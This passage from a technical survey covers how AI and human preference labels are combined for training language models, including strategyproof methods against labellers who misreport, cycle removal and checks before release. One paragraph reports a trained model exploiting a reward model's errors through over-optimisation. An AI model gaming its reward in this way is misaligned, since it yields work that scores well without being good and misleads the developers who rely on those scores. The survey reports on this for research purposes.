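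*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined this loss in human safety labels by modelling each demographic group's judgements separately. A model trained on majority-vote labels would not learn that some groups consider certain content harmful. The paper suggests adding the under-represented groups' rules to the majority model. Since those rules can only mark more content as unsafe, they would not help a minority that finds the majority too strict.

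Another problem with hard labels, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out, is that they reward a model for a decisive choice as much when people were divided as when they agreed. Soft labels avoid this, but they still train one model towards one compromise.

A label can be easier to predict without representing people better. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used ten annotators with different scoring instructions to predict the scores of 14 simulated people, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. Their additive model explained 57.5% of the variance when the target was one randomly chosen person's score for each response, and 69.5% when it was the average of all 14. Averaging removed the differences between the people, which the annotators had failed to predict.

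Disagreement between AI models is also a poor guide to disagreement between people, since models share many errors and may all miss a minority's objection. For requests about contested values, the developer needs judgements from the people concerned and should keep each group's judgements separate. A median is still suitable for requests about facts, code or arithmetic.

### Annotators who try to steer the result

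Robust rules may also be useful when annotators have a stake in the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies human labellers who misreport their preferences to influence the trained model. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting.

One of their examples shows how a labeller can gain by misreporting. Suppose one labeller values only brevity and another only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, and Response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, the total value is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method chooses A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The first labeller's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

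Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make an existing method for pooling preferences perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that fully protects against strategic labelling, can in the worst case achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, where $k$ is the number of labellers.

Their compromise estimates each labeller's reward function separately and takes the median of each coefficient. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. The gain from lying shrinks as each labeller provides more comparisons. If a third labeller also valued only warmth, the median weights would be 0 for brevity and 1 for warmth whether the first labeller lied or answered honestly. The first labeller's real preference would then have no effect, which is the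 same loss of minority values as before.

The results are theoretical and assume, among other things, that rewards are linear in known features. They are also about medians of whole reward functions, so they don't show that taking the median of three probabilities for each pair is strategyproof.

### Removing cycles

When a request has three or more responses, a majority vote can produce contradictory labels even if every annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Scoring each response separately and combining the scores avoids such cycles, because numbers always have an order.

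Individual annotators produce cycles too. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten responses to each problem. Its preferences contained at least one cycle for 64% of problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 38% in MATH. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o. Comparing every pair of ten responses also takes 45 comparisons, so a set can contain a cycle even if nearly all its comparisons are consistent.

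Their method, Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED), treats each response as a point and each preference as an arrow from the better response to the worse one:

1. Add up the annotators' votes to give each arrow a weight.
2. Put any response that beats no other remaining response at the end of the order, and any that loses to none at the front. If there are neither, take the response with the largest surplus of votes won over votes lost and put it next from the front. Repeat until every response has a place.
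3. Delete the arrows that point backwards in this order.
4. Rank each response by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

Suppose five annotators prefer A to B by 5–0, B to C by 4–1 and C to A by 3–2. A has won 7 votes and lost 3, so it ranks first. B ranks second because it beat C. The order A, B, C contradicts only the 3–2 vote for C over A, the narrowest majority in the cycle.

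Hu and colleagues tested PGED on choosing the best of ten responses, using three small annotators. The average score over five benchmarks was 53.7 with a majority vote, 54.9 with summed votes and 57.0 after removing cycles. They also trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the responses that PGED ranked first. A reward model gave the trained Llama 2 an average score of 68.7, compared with 66.6 after training on randomly chosen responses. For Mistral, the scores were 66.6 and 61.1. Hu and colleagues did not train on responses chosen by a plain vote, so the gains from training may come from using three annotators rather than from removing cycles.

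PGED requires many annotator calls to produce preference data. Comparing eight responses with three annotators in both orders takes 168 calls per request. Its guarantee of recovering the true order assumes that annotators make independent errors, and it can't correct a shared preference for length because that preference produces no cycles. The 2026 conference version, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, presents the same method.

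### Do better labels train a better model?

More accurate labels should help, but there is little evidence from trained models, and one result suggests the opposite. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B both to answer requests and to write scoring criteria for each one. A small annotator with fixed weights, Qwen3 1.7B, scored the answers against those criteria, and reinforcement learning used the scores as rewards. The 8B model learned to write criteria that helped the annotator tell the 8B model's newer answers from its older ones.

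They then replaced the single annotator with five small models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and combined their judgements in five ways. The table shows the trained model's average score on 12 benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 69.3% |
| Five, votes plus a penalty for disagreement | 67.7% |
| Five, average score | 67.3% |
| Five, average margin and valid format | 66.4% |
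| Five, the same plus a bonus for agreement | 66.2% |
| Five, majority vote | 66.2% |

Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that the extra annotators used the scale differently, which made the combined scores less informative. The training method compares scores only among answers to the same question, so constant offsets between annotators cancel and can't explain the problem. However, an annotator that spreads its scores more widely could still dominate the average. The extra annotators may also have been poor judges, since three of them had only about 1 billion parameters.

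The differences may be partly noise. When the single annotator's size varied from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the benchmark average varied between 66.5% and 69.3% with no clear pattern, a range nearly as wide as the one in the table. The experiment also didn't test a median or a trimmed mean, and it used live rewards instead of stored preference labels. The results are good evidence that adding weak annotators doesn't automatically help, but they don't show that a single annotator is better in general.

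The same study provides a stronger reason not to judge labels by accuracy alone. A reward model that scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, far above any other method, produced the weakest trained model, at 59.7%. Li, Xin and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the trained model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. A developer choosing between two sets of labels should therefore compare their accuracy and also train a small model on each, with several random seeds.

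### Checks before release

The first check compares the final labels with a human-labelled sample that was not used to choose the panel, set its weights or calibrate it. Lee and colleagues convert each soft label to a winner and count how often it matches the human choice. With 400 pairs and 75% agreement, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. The developer should also report agreement separately for safety requests, because overall agreement can be high even when the labels for those requests are poor. The developer should also repeat the length comparison used when choosing the panel.

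Human labels also need checking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preferences often have no single right answer, which makes it hard to grade labellers against an expert. They propose monitoring labellers' self-consistency instead. If a labeller slips at random on 10% of pairs, two answers to the same pair will match 82% of the time, and even a perfect panel would agree with that labeller on only 90% of pairs. Self-consistency is less useful for AI annotators because they can repeat the same biased verdict almost every time.

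If the panel does poorly on this check, the human labels may be more useful for training an annotator. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers advertising in chatbot responses. A majority vote of its eight untrained annotators matched human choices on 47.9% of items with labelled advertisements and 50.4% of items with unlabelled ones. A single 8B model trained on human preferences matched them on 50.5% and 55.8%, respectively. The choices included a tie, so random guessing would score about 33%.

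The second check recalculates every label with one annotator or one wording left out. A grid of three annotators and three wordings needs six recalculations and no new calls. In the example with probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40, the winner under the mean changes only if the first annotator is left out. The winner under the median changes if either of the other two is left out, because the median of two values is their average. Leaving one out of a panel of three therefore makes the median look less stable than it is. It can also turn a 2–1 vote into a tie, and the developer should count ties separately.

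If leaving out one annotator changes far more labels than leaving out any other, that annotator is worth checking against the human-labelled sample, because it may be the most accurate on the panel or the least. Pairs whose labels change easily are good candidates for a lower weight or a human judgement.

Finally, the developer should store a record of every raw call with the finished labels. Each record should include the exact model version, prompt wording, response order, temperature, full output and any token probabilities, with separate codes for refusals and parsing failures. The developer should include the aggregation rule, offsets, weights and calibration table in the same release. If each record takes up 1 kilobyte, a grid the size of SP²DPO's, judged in both orders, would require roughly 1 gigabyte. With these records, anyone can apply a different rule later without paying for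 the judgements again, even if the original annotator models are no longer available.
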